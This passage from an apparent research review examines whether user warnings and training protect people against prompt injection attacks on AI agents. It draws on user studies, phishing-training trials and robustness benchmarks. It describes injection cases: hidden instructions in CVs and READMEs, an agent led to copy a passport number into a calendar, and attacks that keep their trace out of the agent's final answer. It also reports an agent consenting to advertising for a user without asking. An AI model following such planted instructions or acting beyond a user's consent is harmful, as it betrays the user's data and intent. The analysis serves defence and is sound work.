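The evidence for this explanation is limited. Only about 20 people did each task with the alert, so the rates in the table correspond to eight and ten people for the easier checks and three for each of the harder ones. The researchers also suggested the explanation after seeing the results. They could test it by giving people the same attack with and without an easy way to check the output, such as a link to the other company's fares next to the comparison.

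Even an easy check doesn't help users who see no reason to make it. In the medical task, the depression score is the sum of the answers to nine questions, which are quick to add up, but participants detected only 7.3% of the attacks.

### Trusting an agent more after a warning

Participants who missed the attacks often said at the end that they trusted AI systems more than before, especially if they had seen the persistent reminder or the interrupting alert. One IT professional said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". Participants seem to have taken the warnings as evidence that the system was well protected.

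A warning could leave people both deceived and more confident. Someone who sees an alert, looks at the output and finds nothing wrong may understandably feel that the agent has passed a security check, but most people couldn't find an attack when they looked for one.

Li and colleagues also argue that people value being interrupted, because the alert group rated the experience as highly pleasant. But within that group, the average rating was higher among people who missed the attacks despite the alert (4.59 out of 5) than among those who noticed one (3.96).

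Users' preferences are therefore a poor guide to which warnings work. Participants asked for real-time warnings more often than any other protection, with 61.1% choosing them. The increase in trust was also only self-reported, and it concerned AI systems in general. The researchers did not test whether these participants later checked an agent's work less carefully.

### The missing false alarm rate

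A detection rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate. HAT-Lab could not measure false alarms because every task contained a manipulation. A participant who answered "unsure" every time would have had a perfect detection rate.

With the one-time notice, participants noticed something in 8.6% of tasks but correctly identified the attack in only 2.7%. In the other 5.9%, they may have been reacting to something harmless. With the alert, they noticed something without correctly identifying the attack in 7.8% of tasks. Most of the increase in detection therefore came from correct descriptions, which suggests that the alert did more than make people vaguely suspicious. But the alert itself may have helped them describe what was wrong.

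The alert, which appeared in response to suspicious output, also had the advantage of being tested on tasks that almost always contained a real attack. In ordinary use, it would sometimes appear when nothing was wrong, and people who saw many false alerts might start dismissing them all.

Real attacks are also much rarer than those in the experiment. In the web archive, Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about one page in 124,000. If someone wrongly suspected 1% of clean pages, they would raise about 1,240 false alarms for every page with an injection. The proportion would differ for the pages and documents that people give to their assistants, and the search probably missed some injections. But even a low false alarm rate can make a user's suspicions nearly useless when attacks are rare.

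The questionnaires may also have affected the detection rates. In the published example, for the cover letter task, participants reported whether they had noticed anything and then read about the manipulation. If the other questionnaires followed the same pattern, participants would have known about one attack before they reported on the next. This could have made them more alert, or more willing to say they were unsure, than people using an agent at work.

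A better test would mix tampered and untampered tasks, include some false alerts, and reveal the attacks only at the end. Researchers could then calculate d′, as Clerc and colleagues did for poor prompts, to see whether a warning makes people better at recognising attacks or only more suspicious.

### Who notices an attack

Before the tasks, 75.3% of participants were confident that they could identify problems in AI output, and 75.9% said they often checked it. As in the studies of AI literacy, these self-reports were a poor measure of behaviour. Confident participants detected 8.0% of attacks, compared with 8.9% for less confident participants. Those who said they often checked detected 8.3%, compared with 8.2% for those who said they checked less often.

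Li and colleagues conclude that the people who notice attacks have a "security mindset", a habit of questioning what the agent does. Some of their evidence for this is inconsistent. The 85 people who noticed an attack started with less trust in AI than the others, averaging 3.68 compared with 3.96 on a scale from 1 to 5. The p-value for this difference is 0.021 in the text but 0.007 in the table. For how often people said they checked AI output, the p-value is 0.045 in the text but 0.054 in the table, and only the first is below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. A separate analysis found no relationship between initial trust and detection.

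Trust during the task was more closely related to detection. Participants who rated the output low on trust detected 23.2% of attacks, compared with 7.0% for the rest. But they gave those ratings after seeing the output, so noticing a problem, such as an invented citation, may have lowered their trust.

The same difficulty applies to people who said they had relied on their own judgement. They detected problems in 19.6% of tasks, compared with about 11% for everyone else. Questioning the output may have helped them find the attacks, or they may have started questioning it after noticing something odd. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to practise questioning an agent's work.

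IT professionals had a lower detection rate than other participants with every type of warning. Across the three types, professionals detected 44 of 357 attacks (12.3%) and the others detected 84 of 552 (15.2%), a gap that could easily be due to chance. Li and colleagues call this the "expert's paradox" and suggest that experts judge the quality of what an agent produces but assume the process behind it is sound, which is a stronger conclusion than the gap supports.

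The two groups may also have done different tasks, because the researchers assigned the medical and coding tasks to people with relevant backgrounds. Professionals may therefore have encountered attacks that were harder to spot. In the task of suggesting a software package, professionals detected none of the attacks and the others detected 8.1%, but this comparison involves few people. The results suggest that technical knowledge gave people no obvious protection, but they do not show that it made them more vulnerable.

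Li and colleagues also describe a gap between knowing about risks and acting on them. Participants rated the attack on the medical report as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, yet they rarely noticed it. However, the published questionnaire asked about severity only after revealing the manipulation, so the ratings don't show that participants were aware of the risk while they were working.

### The claim that experience makes people more careful

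Li and colleagues propose using HAT-Lab as a "security flight simulator", where people can encounter attacks safely and learn from them. They report that more than 90% of the people who noticed a risk with the reminder or the alert said they would be more cautious in future. They call this group "deceived users" in the introduction, but the figure covers only people who had noticed a risk.

The figure is weak evidence that the experience teaches people to detect attacks. Participants stated an intention immediately after a session about AI security, and nobody tested them with new attacks. The people who noticed a risk were already the most successful at the task, so the figure does not show how the experience affected those who most needed to learn. Some people who missed every attack reported trusting AI more afterwards.

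A simulator might still help if people found out what they had missed and then practised on new cases. The French workshop on chatbot answers suggests that practice can change what pupils do, at least for a few days. To test whether practice also changes how people respond to attacks, researchers would have to compare the later behaviour of trained and untrained people, as trials of phishing training have done.

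### Overseeing an agent on a manipulative website

Some products let a person watch an agent and take over if something goes wrong. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of oversight in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. They used websites with 16 types of dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices against their interests, including preselected options, hidden information and unnecessary extra steps. Unlike the injections in web pages and CVs, these designs work on people as well as on AI.

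In one example, a user told an agent running on GPT-4o to subscribe to a content creator. The page made it seem that subscribers had to accept personalised advertising, so the agent ticked the box without asking the user. As a result, the user ended up sharing personal information for advertising.

Tang and colleagues first tested six agents without supervision. They recorded whether an agent's stated reasoning mentioned the manipulation and whether its actions avoided the harm. Agents often failed to recognise the dark patterns, and even when they did, they tended to put finishing the task ahead of protecting the user.

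The researchers then compared the best-performing agent with people working alone and with people who supervised that agent. Supervisors could watch each action, take control and let the agent continue. They had two advantages over the participants in HAT-Lab: the manipulation was on the page in front of them, and they could intervene before the agent finished.

Supervision helped the agent avoid more of the manipulations, but some manipulative designs still worked. Following the agent's work took mental effort, and supervisors had limited control over it. They also focused too narrowly on parts of what the agent was doing, much as people in HAT-Lab who concentrated on their task overlooked signs of an attack.

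People working alone gave in to dark patterns out of habit or because they took mental shortcuts, while agents followed a procedure and missed its consequences. A supervisor can help most where the agent makes a mistake that a person would not. For example, a supervisor might know that a subscription does not require consent to advertising and stop the agent from giving it. But a supervisor who usually accepts a website's preselected options may let the agent accept them too.

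### Guessing how a classifier will misread an image

People can be good at recognising how an image will fool a model if they are asked to guess the model's answer. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people images that fool classifiers, including patterns that look meaningless at first. Participants saw the classifier's wrong label alongside other possible labels, and they often guessed correctly which one was the classifier's.

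Suppose a classifier labels a pattern of yellow and black stripes a school bus. Few people would call it a bus if they saw it without explanation, but someone asked whether the classifier had labelled it a bus or a violin would probably choose the bus. People can use the colours and shapes that misled the classifier to guess its label.

Participants predicted the output for an unusual input, which is a form of simulatability and differs from detection. They knew they were looking for a machine's answer, and the list of options contained it. A user who receives a manipulated image has neither advantage and may have no reason to think about the classifier. An attacker can also make changes too small for a person to see.

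With text, users usually have more trouble noticing an attack than understanding what it is meant to do. A recruiter who saw a sentence telling an AI to recommend an applicant would understand its purpose immediately. But the sentence is invisible on the page, and the resulting recommendation may look like any other.

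## Whether training users reduces successful attacks

The most direct test of whether training protects users would be to teach one randomly chosen group about prompt injection and another something unrelated, then compare how often the same planted instructions succeed against each group's assistants.

There seems to be no published trial of this kind with ordinary users, although the search behind this statement, of research preprints in October 2026, was too brief to rule one out. *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Rossi, Michel and colleagues, 2024) suggested studying how to train users to detect scams and malware that involve language models. The closest AI studies since then have measured test answers, game players' intentions, or how well players repaired their own defences in a game. The best evidence from real workplaces comes from phishing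 studies.

### A three-minute lesson and a game

Aydin (2025), in *Think First, Verify Always*, randomly assigned 151 American adults to one of two three-minute lessons. One taught people to pause before responding to urgent requests and to confirm important information through another channel. The other covered ordinary computer security, such as software updates, passwords and backups. On an 18-question test immediately afterwards, the "Think First" group scored 65.3% and the other group 57.4%, a statistically significant difference of 7.87 percentage points.

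Most of the test did not involve anyone trying to manipulate the participant into doing something. Thirteen questions asked people to judge factual claims, such as a supposed NASA discovery of liquid water on Pluto. Only three described a deceptive request:

- an urgent request, apparently from the finance department, to fill in a form
- a message from the chief executive's supposed Gmail address asking for gift cards
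- a password reset link that claimed to come from IT support

On these three questions, the "Think First" group gave the best available answer 84.7% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the other group. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.064). None of the questions involved a prompt injection.

The best answer to all three was to check with the supposed sender through an official channel, which the "Think First" lesson had just told people to do. The test shows, then, that people could apply the advice within minutes of reading it. But the comparison lesson included a short list of the signs of phishing, so the study may understate the benefit over having no lesson. Aydin acknowledges that the questions measured what people intended to do and that the study did not test whether the effect lasted.

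Fu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a game called *Cracking Aegis* with 22 people. Players take the attacker's role, impersonating a missing scientist to try to talk an AI agent called Aegis into revealing passwords, surveillance logs and private messages. They invented stories and built emotional rapport with the agent, and afterwards drew comparisons with phishing and impersonation. In interviews, they said they intended to share less personal information with AI systems.

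These are statements of intention, like those of the HAT-Lab participants who noticed a risk and told Li and colleagues they would be more cautious. Players of the game learned that a chatbot can give away secrets, which is a good reason not to tell it any. But they did not practise the skill that users of an agent need, which is recognising when someone else has manipulated an assistant working for them.

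### Learning from a successful attack

*What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides behavioural evidence from people who had been attacked, though as players of an online game, Tensor Trust. It analysed 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. Each player protected a virtual bank account by writing instructions for a language model, which had to reply "access granted" when it received a secret code. Other players tried to get the same reply by sending the model text of their own. Account owners could read every attack against them, along with the model's reply and whether the attack had succeeded.

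After 27% of the 12,531 breaches studied, the account's owner returned to the game within a week. In 78% of those cases, the owner had changed the account's defence by the end of that week, usually by rewriting the instructions. Many owners would probably have made changes anyway. A breach raised the chance of a change within a day by only 3.3 percentage points compared with a failed attack on the same player.

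The changes seem to have worked against similar attacks. Chen and colleagues grouped attacks into families of nearly identical texts. In 218 cases, a player faced attacks from the same family both before and after changing their defence. The family's success rate against that player fell from 54% to 24%, while its success rate against other players fell only from 30% to 28%. When players made no change, later attacks from the same family succeeded 55% of the time.

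A more careful comparison used 203 breaches where attackers had used the same family of texts against both the breached player and other players, before and after the change. The table shows how much more the family's success rate fell against the breached player than against the others, depending on how similar two texts had to be to count as one family.

| Attacks counted as the same family | Extra fall in success rate, in points | 95% confidence interval |
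|---|---|---|
| Loosely similar texts | 16.5 | 6.2 to 29.0 |
| Similar texts (the main definition) | 24.5 | 13.3 to 36.2 |
| Very similar texts | 37.8 | 26.9 to 50.1 |
| Only the identical text | 47.4 | 35.9 to 60.9 |

The pattern suggests that players got better at stopping the attack they had seen than at stopping attacks in general, though the estimates come from different sets of breaches and neighbouring intervals overlap. The study did not measure whether players suffered fewer breaches overall, and an attacker whose text failed could try something quite different.

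Chen and colleagues did not randomly assign players to change a defence, so those who changed one may have differed from those who did not. Like developers, the players also wrote the instructions that protected the model and could read the exact text that had defeated it. Someone whose email assistant follows a hidden instruction usually can do neither.

Reading the attacks also taught players to attack. When a text broke a player's defences, that player reused it against someone else within a week 10.0% of the time. The rate was 0.03% for similar texts that were circulating at the time but had never reached the player. Nearly all of this reuse came from people who were already attacking others, which the game rewarded, so it is weak evidence of what office workers would do. Chen and colleagues suggest testing whether security tools should describe the technique behind an attack without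 showing its full text.

### Eight months of simulated phishing

Researchers have tested phishing training on a much larger scale. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation. The organisation sent each employee a simulated phishing email about once a month for eight months of 2023. It used ten different emails, which employees received in one of four orders. Employees who clicked the link failed that month's test.

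The trial included 19,789 employees. The organisation had randomly divided them into five groups, which determined what they saw after clicking:

- **Control:** an error page that did not mention phishing
- **Generic static:** a page of tips on avoiding phishing
- **Generic interactive:** questions about an example of a phishing email
- **Contextual static:** the email they had just clicked on, with its warning signs highlighted
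- **Contextual interactive:** questions about the email they had just clicked on

The table shows the percentage of employees who clicked on each email. The last column is the average of the four training groups.

| Subject of the email | Control group | Training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.8% |
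| Shared document | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| OneDrive document | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| DocuSign document | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Across the ten emails, the average click rate was about 12% in the training groups, 1.7 percentage points lower than without training. After adjustment for differences between emails, the odds of clicking were 9.5% lower with training (95% confidence interval 5% to 14%). The effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. No type of training was consistently the best.

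The choice of email mattered far more than training did. An attacker who wrote about the vacation policy instead of an Outlook password would have fooled more than 15 times as many trained employees. Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked on at least one phishing email, and hundreds clicked on the eighth email after avoiding the first seven.

The 1.7-point difference across the whole programme understates how much the lessons helped the people who saw them. Only employees who clicked received a lesson, so most people in the training groups had not yet had one when a given email arrived. The share of employees who had clicked at least once rose steadily from 9.7% after the first month to 56% after the last. If the rise was even, an average of about 30% had already had a lesson when each later email arrived. The entire difference between the groups must come from those people,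 which implies a reduction of roughly 6 points among them. An employer that trains people only when they click still gets only the 1.7-point reduction overall.

The trial did not record how often employees ignored or distrusted genuine emails, so it cannot show whether the lessons made them better at recognising phishing or only more reluctant to click on anything.

### Lessons that people closed at once

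Most employees paid little attention to the lessons. Between 37% and 51% of sessions, depending on the type of training, lasted zero seconds because the employee closed the page immediately. More than half ended within ten seconds. Employees completed 24% of all sessions, but only 15.6% of those with generic questions, which they had to answer in full to finish.

Ho and colleagues found no sign that employees had grown tired of the training, since they completed 23% of their first sessions and 24% of later ones. More likely, they left sessions unfinished because they were trying to get on with their work. Volunteers in laboratory studies, which often found larger benefits, had agreed to spend time on the training, in one case about 15 minutes.

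Among employees in the interactive groups, those who had completed at least one lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who had not. This is the most encouraging figure in the study, but it is hard to interpret because the organisation randomly assigned the lessons while employees decided whether to finish them. People who take the time to answer questions about phishing may already be more careful with email.

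Ho and colleagues argue that carefulness cannot be the whole explanation, because employees who completed a static lesson did no better than those who closed it. If finishing a lesson only showed that someone was careful, it should have predicted fewer clicks for both static and interactive lessons. But finishing a static lesson only required pressing a button at the bottom of a page, while finishing an interactive one took real effort and so may have been a better sign of carefulness. The researchers leave open whether the people who closed the lessons would benefit if someone persuaded them to finish.

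Even if the lesson caused the whole 19% reduction, few employees would have benefited, because only about a fifth of interactive sessions were completed. The average reduction among people who were shown a lesson would be about 4%.

Completing more lessons did not help either. In the static groups, each additional completed lesson was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking later. This is probably partly because only people who keep clicking can complete several lessons, although the analysis controlled for the number of previous failures. The interactive groups showed no such increase.

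Ho and colleagues also looked at the mandatory annual online security course. Employees who had completed it in the previous month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier, so any benefit did not depend on how recently people had taken it. This does not show that the course was useless, because nearly everyone had taken it at some point. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that scores on security quizzes improved after training but returned to their previous level within four or five months, or in one case within a month.

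### Reminders without lessons

Two studies by Lain and colleagues also included employees who received no training. Ho and colleagues describe the first as the largest of its kind, with 14,000 employees who received eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months. Those who clicked saw a page with several paragraphs of advice and could start an optional exercise. Employees who received this training clicked on significantly more of the emails than the control group did.

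The later, smaller study found that training could slightly reduce clicks. But employees who received it did no better than those who received only an email warning of consequences if they failed again. This suggests that the benefit came mainly from being reminded that phishing exists rather than from learning how to recognise it.

The UC San Diego results fit that explanation fairly well. Training reduced clicks a little even though most people barely looked at the lessons, and the four types of lesson had similar effects. The control group saw an error page that did not mention phishing, while the training groups learned that they had fallen for a test and could also read some advice. Another group told only "this was a phishing test" would have separated the effect of learning about the test from the effect of the advice.

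Another randomised trial, by Caputo and colleagues, found no significant difference after three rounds of simulated phishing. Results from the randomised trials in real workplaces therefore range from a small benefit to a small harm. Each trial tested lessons that people could skip, so one could still argue that employers should make them compulsory.

### The report of a 52% fall

In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) sent more than 13,000 simulated phishing emails to more than 1,300 employees of 20 European companies during 2024. Employees who clicked a link, opened an attachment or entered personal details had to complete a short course before returning to work. The emails' success rate was 8.5% in January, before the training began, and averaged 4.2% in the last three months of the year. Tóth and colleagues report a 52% reduction within six to eight months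 and attribute it to the training.

All the employees took part in the training programme, so the study had no untrained control group. The researchers compared later months with January. They also compared the final rate with an industry average of 4.1%, but that figure comes from a company that sells security training, and it covers organisations that were already training their staff.

Without a control group, a fall in clicks could have causes other than training. Tóth and colleagues used 31 types of email, whose success rates ranged from 0% to 36%, and nobody received the same type twice. A different mixture of emails could therefore change the monthly rate even if employees learned nothing. At the rates measured at UC San Diego, an employer that sent the vacation email in January and the Outlook email in July would have seen clicks fall by about 94% without any training.

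The lowest rate, 2.8%, came in August, when many employees were on holiday and ignored their email. The researchers also used a model that allowed for differences between individuals and months, but they used it to examine which features of the emails led to unsafe actions. It could not show what the same employees would have done without the training.

Tóth and colleagues also found that 70% of employees who failed a test did not fail a second time. They report this as a 70% lower likelihood of failing again, but the figure doesn't measure a reduction. Each employee received about ten emails, and the emails' average success rate was 5.1%. At that rate, someone with five emails left would have a 77% chance of avoiding them all. People who have clicked once are probably more likely than average to click again, so the training may have helped some of them, but most would not have failed a second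 time even without it.

The study's best evidence in favour of training concerns new employees. During periods when many people joined, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about 25% of successful attacks. They were therefore at least three times as likely to be fooled as longer-serving colleagues. Months of practice may have made those colleagues more resistant, but new employees also know less about what a normal message from their company looks like, and they had already passed an introductory security course.

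Compulsory lessons may still work better than optional ones. The UC San Diego trial and the European study don't settle the question, because employees in the first could close the page and the second had no untrained group. An employer could test this by randomly choosing which of the employees who clicked had to finish the lesson.

In *Does Phishing Training Work?*, Rozema and Davis (2025) randomly assigned about 4,000 employees of an American financial technology company to a traditional lecture, interactive training or no training. Their poster reports that interactive training increased reporting of phishing emails by 37% compared with the control group. Reporting lets a security team warn others, but it is not the same as avoiding the attack, and the poster gives no figure for the effect of training on clicks. The poster is weak evidence that training works, because Rozema and Davis's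 final paper was less favourable to training.

### Why the same people click again

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 19,341 employees of a large American university, who received simulated phishing emails in 17 campaigns between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked in one campaign were shown a lesson, but they clicked in the next campaign 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not clicked. If the lessons taught people to recognise phishing, those who had just seen one should have been less likely to click the next time.

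Some people are more prone to clicking, perhaps because they are busier or know less about computers, and this explains part of the gap. The rest could be an effect of the click and the lesson that followed. To separate the two, Hydari and colleagues weighted the records so that employees who had clicked had similar histories to those who had not. They also adjusted for lasting differences between individuals. They estimate that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

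The study can't separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of clicking, because it compares people who clicked and had a lesson with people who did neither. Without the lesson, a click might have made another click even more likely. The UC San Diego trial is better evidence of whether a lesson helps, because employees in its control group who clicked saw only an error page.

The university records suggest how lessons might be improved. People were more likely to click again when the next email used similar tricks, although a lesson about those tricks should have made this less likely. The effect largely disappeared after lessons that explained how phishing exploits emotions and mental shortcuts, or that urged people to report suspicious messages. It was slightly stronger after lessons that showed the email with its warning signs marked. However, there were only 17 campaigns, each with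 one email and one lesson, so it is hard to be sure whether the lesson's design or something about the email made the difference.

Employees who spent time on the lesson were also more likely to click again than those who dismissed it. Hydari and colleagues think that a test without consequences may embolden people, because they click, read a page and find that nothing bad has happened. That would fit Lain and colleagues' finding that a warning of consequences worked as well as training. It is harder to reconcile with the lower click rates among UC San Diego employees who finished an interactive lesson. In both studies, however, employees chose how much attention to pay to the lesson.

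### From phishing to prompt injection

A phishing attacker has to deceive the employee who reads the message and decides whether to click, so training can teach employees what to look for, such as an altered sender address. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker targets the model, and the user may see only the agent's answer, as with the supplier's report. Practice in spotting suspicious wording doesn't help when the user can't see the injected text.

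Doing nothing also protects people from phishing, but not from attacks on their AI agents. An employee who ignores a phishing email is safe from it even if they didn't recognise it as an attack, which is why clicks fell in August at the European companies. But an agent that sorts someone's email while they are on holiday still reads every message, and if it follows a planted instruction and nobody steps in, the attack succeeds. To prevent this, the user has to notice the problem and act in time, or have set limits on the agent beforehand.

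Phishing also tends to leave the victim with something odd, such as a login page that leads nowhere, but an agent may carry out the attacker's instruction while also doing exactly what the user asked. *SecPO* (2026) examines 140 attacks that succeeded in agent tasks against a model trained with its method for resisting prompt injection. In 75 of them, the agent also completed the user's task. In one example, the task was to repair a software project's environment. The project's README, a file that explains how to use the software, contained an unrelated demand for new code. The agent made the repair, but also wrote and ran the new code, which used MD5, a weak way of fingerprinting data.

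A user who checked only whether the project now worked would have missed the attack. To find it, they would have had to look for actions they had not asked for, which is a different skill from judging whether an email is genuine.

Some attacks on AI users are much closer to phishing. Rossi and colleagues describe "user-driven" injections, in which an attacker persuades someone to copy a harmful prompt into a chatbot, for instance by promising better answers. The attacker deceives the user, who can read the prompt before using it. Rossi and colleagues advise checking that every instruction in a copied prompt makes sense for the task. A lesson could teach this much as phishing training teaches people to check a link.

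When an agent asks for permission before it acts, the user can also judge the request. A trained user might refuse if an agent that was supposed to summarise a document asks to send an email to a stranger. But according to *SecPO*, the injections that got through often presented the unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. They resemble the vacation and dress code emails, which succeeded because they looked like ordinary workplace messages. Training made almost no difference to clicks on the vacation email, the most successful of the ten.

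The phishing trials therefore give little reason to expect that training people to recognise prompt injections would help much. Employees gained little from the lessons even though they could see the phishing emails, and the same kind of lesson would probably achieve less where users cannot see the attack. The trials are not evidence about other kinds of lesson, such as how to limit what an agent can read, send or buy, because those precautions do not depend on recognising an attack.

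The methods of the phishing trials apply to AI agents better than their numbers do. An employer could put harmless test instructions in documents that its employees' agents read, then compare how often the agents followed them for employees who had and had not taken a lesson. The employer would also need to include documents without these instructions, to see whether the lesson made people reject good work, as the Estonian lesson on ChatGPT's mistakes did.

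Such a trial would need several thousand people in each group, each facing one attack, to reliably detect a drop in the success rate from about 14% without training to 12% with it, the average rates for the phishing emails. The AI studies that have tested lessons on users had between a few dozen and a few hundred participants. A study of that size could detect a large improvement, but it would probably miss one as small as the improvement at UC San Diego.

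## How much protection user knowledge can give

Suppose a lesson or warning did raise the share of injections that users catch. Its value would depend on how often the model follows an injection in the first place. Let q be the probability that the model follows one and d the probability that the user then stops the attack, so an injection gets past both with probability q(1 − d). If an assistant reads n injections and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is

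1 − (1 − q(1 − d))^n.

### From detection to risk

In a hypothetical case, q is 5% and an assistant reads 20 injections in a year. The values of d in the table are the detection rates that Li and colleagues measured in HAT-Lab.

| Case | q | d | Chance of at least one successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user never stops an attack | 5% | 0% | 64% |
| One-time notice | 5% | 8.6% | 61% |
| Interrupting alert | 5% | 25% | 53% |
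| One-time notice, model half as likely to follow injections | 2.5% | 8.6% | 37% |

Nearly tripling the detection rate lowers the risk by only 7.3 percentage points, because users still miss three-quarters of the attacks. Halving q lowers it by about 24 points. Without a better model, users would have to stop 54% of attacks to get the same reduction.

These values of d are generous, because HAT-Lab measured whether people noticed attacks, not whether they stopped them. If only the people who correctly identified the attack could have stopped it, d would be 2.7% and the risk 63% with the notice, and d would be 17.2% and the risk 57% with the alert.

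Measured values of q vary widely. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports tests with 1,130 injections from a public competition, chosen because they worked on several models. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an older model on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Both sources also report success rates for repeated attempts, which can be used to check the formula (with d = 0, since no user was involved).

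| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula overestimates the risk in every row, probably because the attempts were not independent. Some situations are easy to attack and others nearly impossible, so an attacker who has failed several times in one situation will probably fail again.

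The same could be true of users. Suppose half of them give their assistants tasks in which q is 10%, and the other half tasks in which it is zero. The average q is still 5%, but the average risk after 20 injections is 44% instead of 64%, and the risk for the vulnerable half is 88%. The formula is therefore better for comparing changes in q and d than for predicting a particular person's risk.

User detection adds less when the model is more robust. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2%, going from the notice to the alert would lower the risk over 20 injections from 3.6% to 3.0%. The user would catch far fewer attacks but would have to stay just as watchful.

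### One real alarm in 200

Watchfulness also causes false alarms. Suppose one document in 1,000 is manipulated, and a user detects 25% of the manipulated documents but wrongly suspects 5% of the clean ones. Out of 100,000 documents, the user would detect 25 of the 100 manipulated ones and wrongly suspect 4,995 clean ones.

| | Manipulated | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 100 | 99,900 |
| Documents the user suspects | 25 | 4,995 |

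Only 25 of the 5,020 alarms are real, or about one in 200. If each alarm takes five minutes to investigate, the user spends nearly 17 hours for every attack caught. Half of the alarms would be real if the user wrongly suspected only about one clean document in 4,000.

The 5% is an assumption, since HAT-Lab had no clean tasks. The result also depends heavily on how common attacks are. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) assumes an attack rate of 1%, which is close to an estimate for CVs but higher than estimates for web pages. At that rate, about one alarm in 21 would be real. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on one in 124,000 pages on the public web, and at that rate about one alarm in 25,000 would be real. They call their count a lower bound, partly because their search could not detect sites that show an injection only to AI agents.

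Automated detectors raise false alarms too. The probes in the study, which use a model's internal activations, can do well on standard tests by tracking how far a conversation has gone and how much text the agent has just read. This leads to false alarms on harmless runs of the same tasks. But software can investigate an alarm much faster than a person can. At the study's assumed rate of about one second per automated second check, 200 alarms would take less than four minutes.

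### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who sees a defence can change both q and d. To raise q, the attacker tests different wordings against the defended model and keeps those that work. Researchers call this an adaptive attack, as opposed to a fixed attack written in advance.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to resist injections. Injections developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time against that model but only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. When the researchers developed new injections against Gemini 2.5 itself, the success rate reached 94.6% in one scenario, where the attacker wanted the model to copy a passport number into a shared calendar event. The researchers write that without this second test, they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

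*SecPO* reports a similar gap for Meta-SecAlign, an earlier method of training models to resist injections. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) finds a smaller average gap across several defences for Qwen3-4B, a small model.

| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5's training | 18% | Up to 94.6% |
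| Meta-SecAlign | 2.2% | 78.8% |
| SecPO | 0% | 8.8% |
| Average of several defences, Qwen3-4B | 21.7% | 41.8% |

Adaptive attacks succeeded 81.3% of the time with no defence, and Meta-SecAlign barely reduced that rate. SecPO reduced it much more, although some attacks still succeeded.

These adaptive rates do not give q for a single document. The figures for Meta-SecAlign and SecPO, for example, count a task as lost if any of 800 attempts succeeded. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know exactly which system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect.

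An attacker can lower d by making the injection harder for the user to notice. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering, in which an attacker deceives people by seeming legitimate. One example is an email that appears to follow up on a discussion about restructuring and includes a request to submit an employee's details to a "compliance validation system". *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) shows that attackers can also keep any trace of the attack out of the agent's final answer.

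An attacker wants to maximise q(1 − d), so a lesson about one kind of attack may help less than it seems to. For example, an attacker might be able to choose between a blunt injection and a subtle one.

| Injection | q | d before the lesson | Success rate before | d after the lesson | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 8% | 25% | 6.0% | 60% | 3.2% |
| Subtle | 5% | 5% | 4.75% | 5% | 4.75% |

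Before the lesson, the attacker uses the blunt injection and succeeds 6% of the time. The lesson teaches users to recognise blunt injections, and a test with only that kind would show successful attacks falling by 47%. But the attacker switches to the subtle injection, so the real reduction is 21%. A defence trained on only one kind of injection has the same weakness.

### Attacks that technical defences still miss

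Software defenses also fail, so it would be unfair to compare users with perfect software. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that attacks people devised in a public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But when they used AI agents to search for new injections, even the most robust models they tested were still vulnerable. Attacks also succeeded more often as the attacking agents became more capable.

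In this test, the injections asked for harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's vital signs after booking a tutoring session. A model might have refused an obviously harmful action. The researchers also switched off the protections that Google's products add to Gemini.

Such protections can make a large difference. The table shows Anthropic's results for Opus 5 with extended thinking, in which the model reasons before it answers. The safeguards were probes that inspect incoming text. For browsing, they also included a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions.

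| Setting | Attempts that succeeded, without / with safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, without / with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
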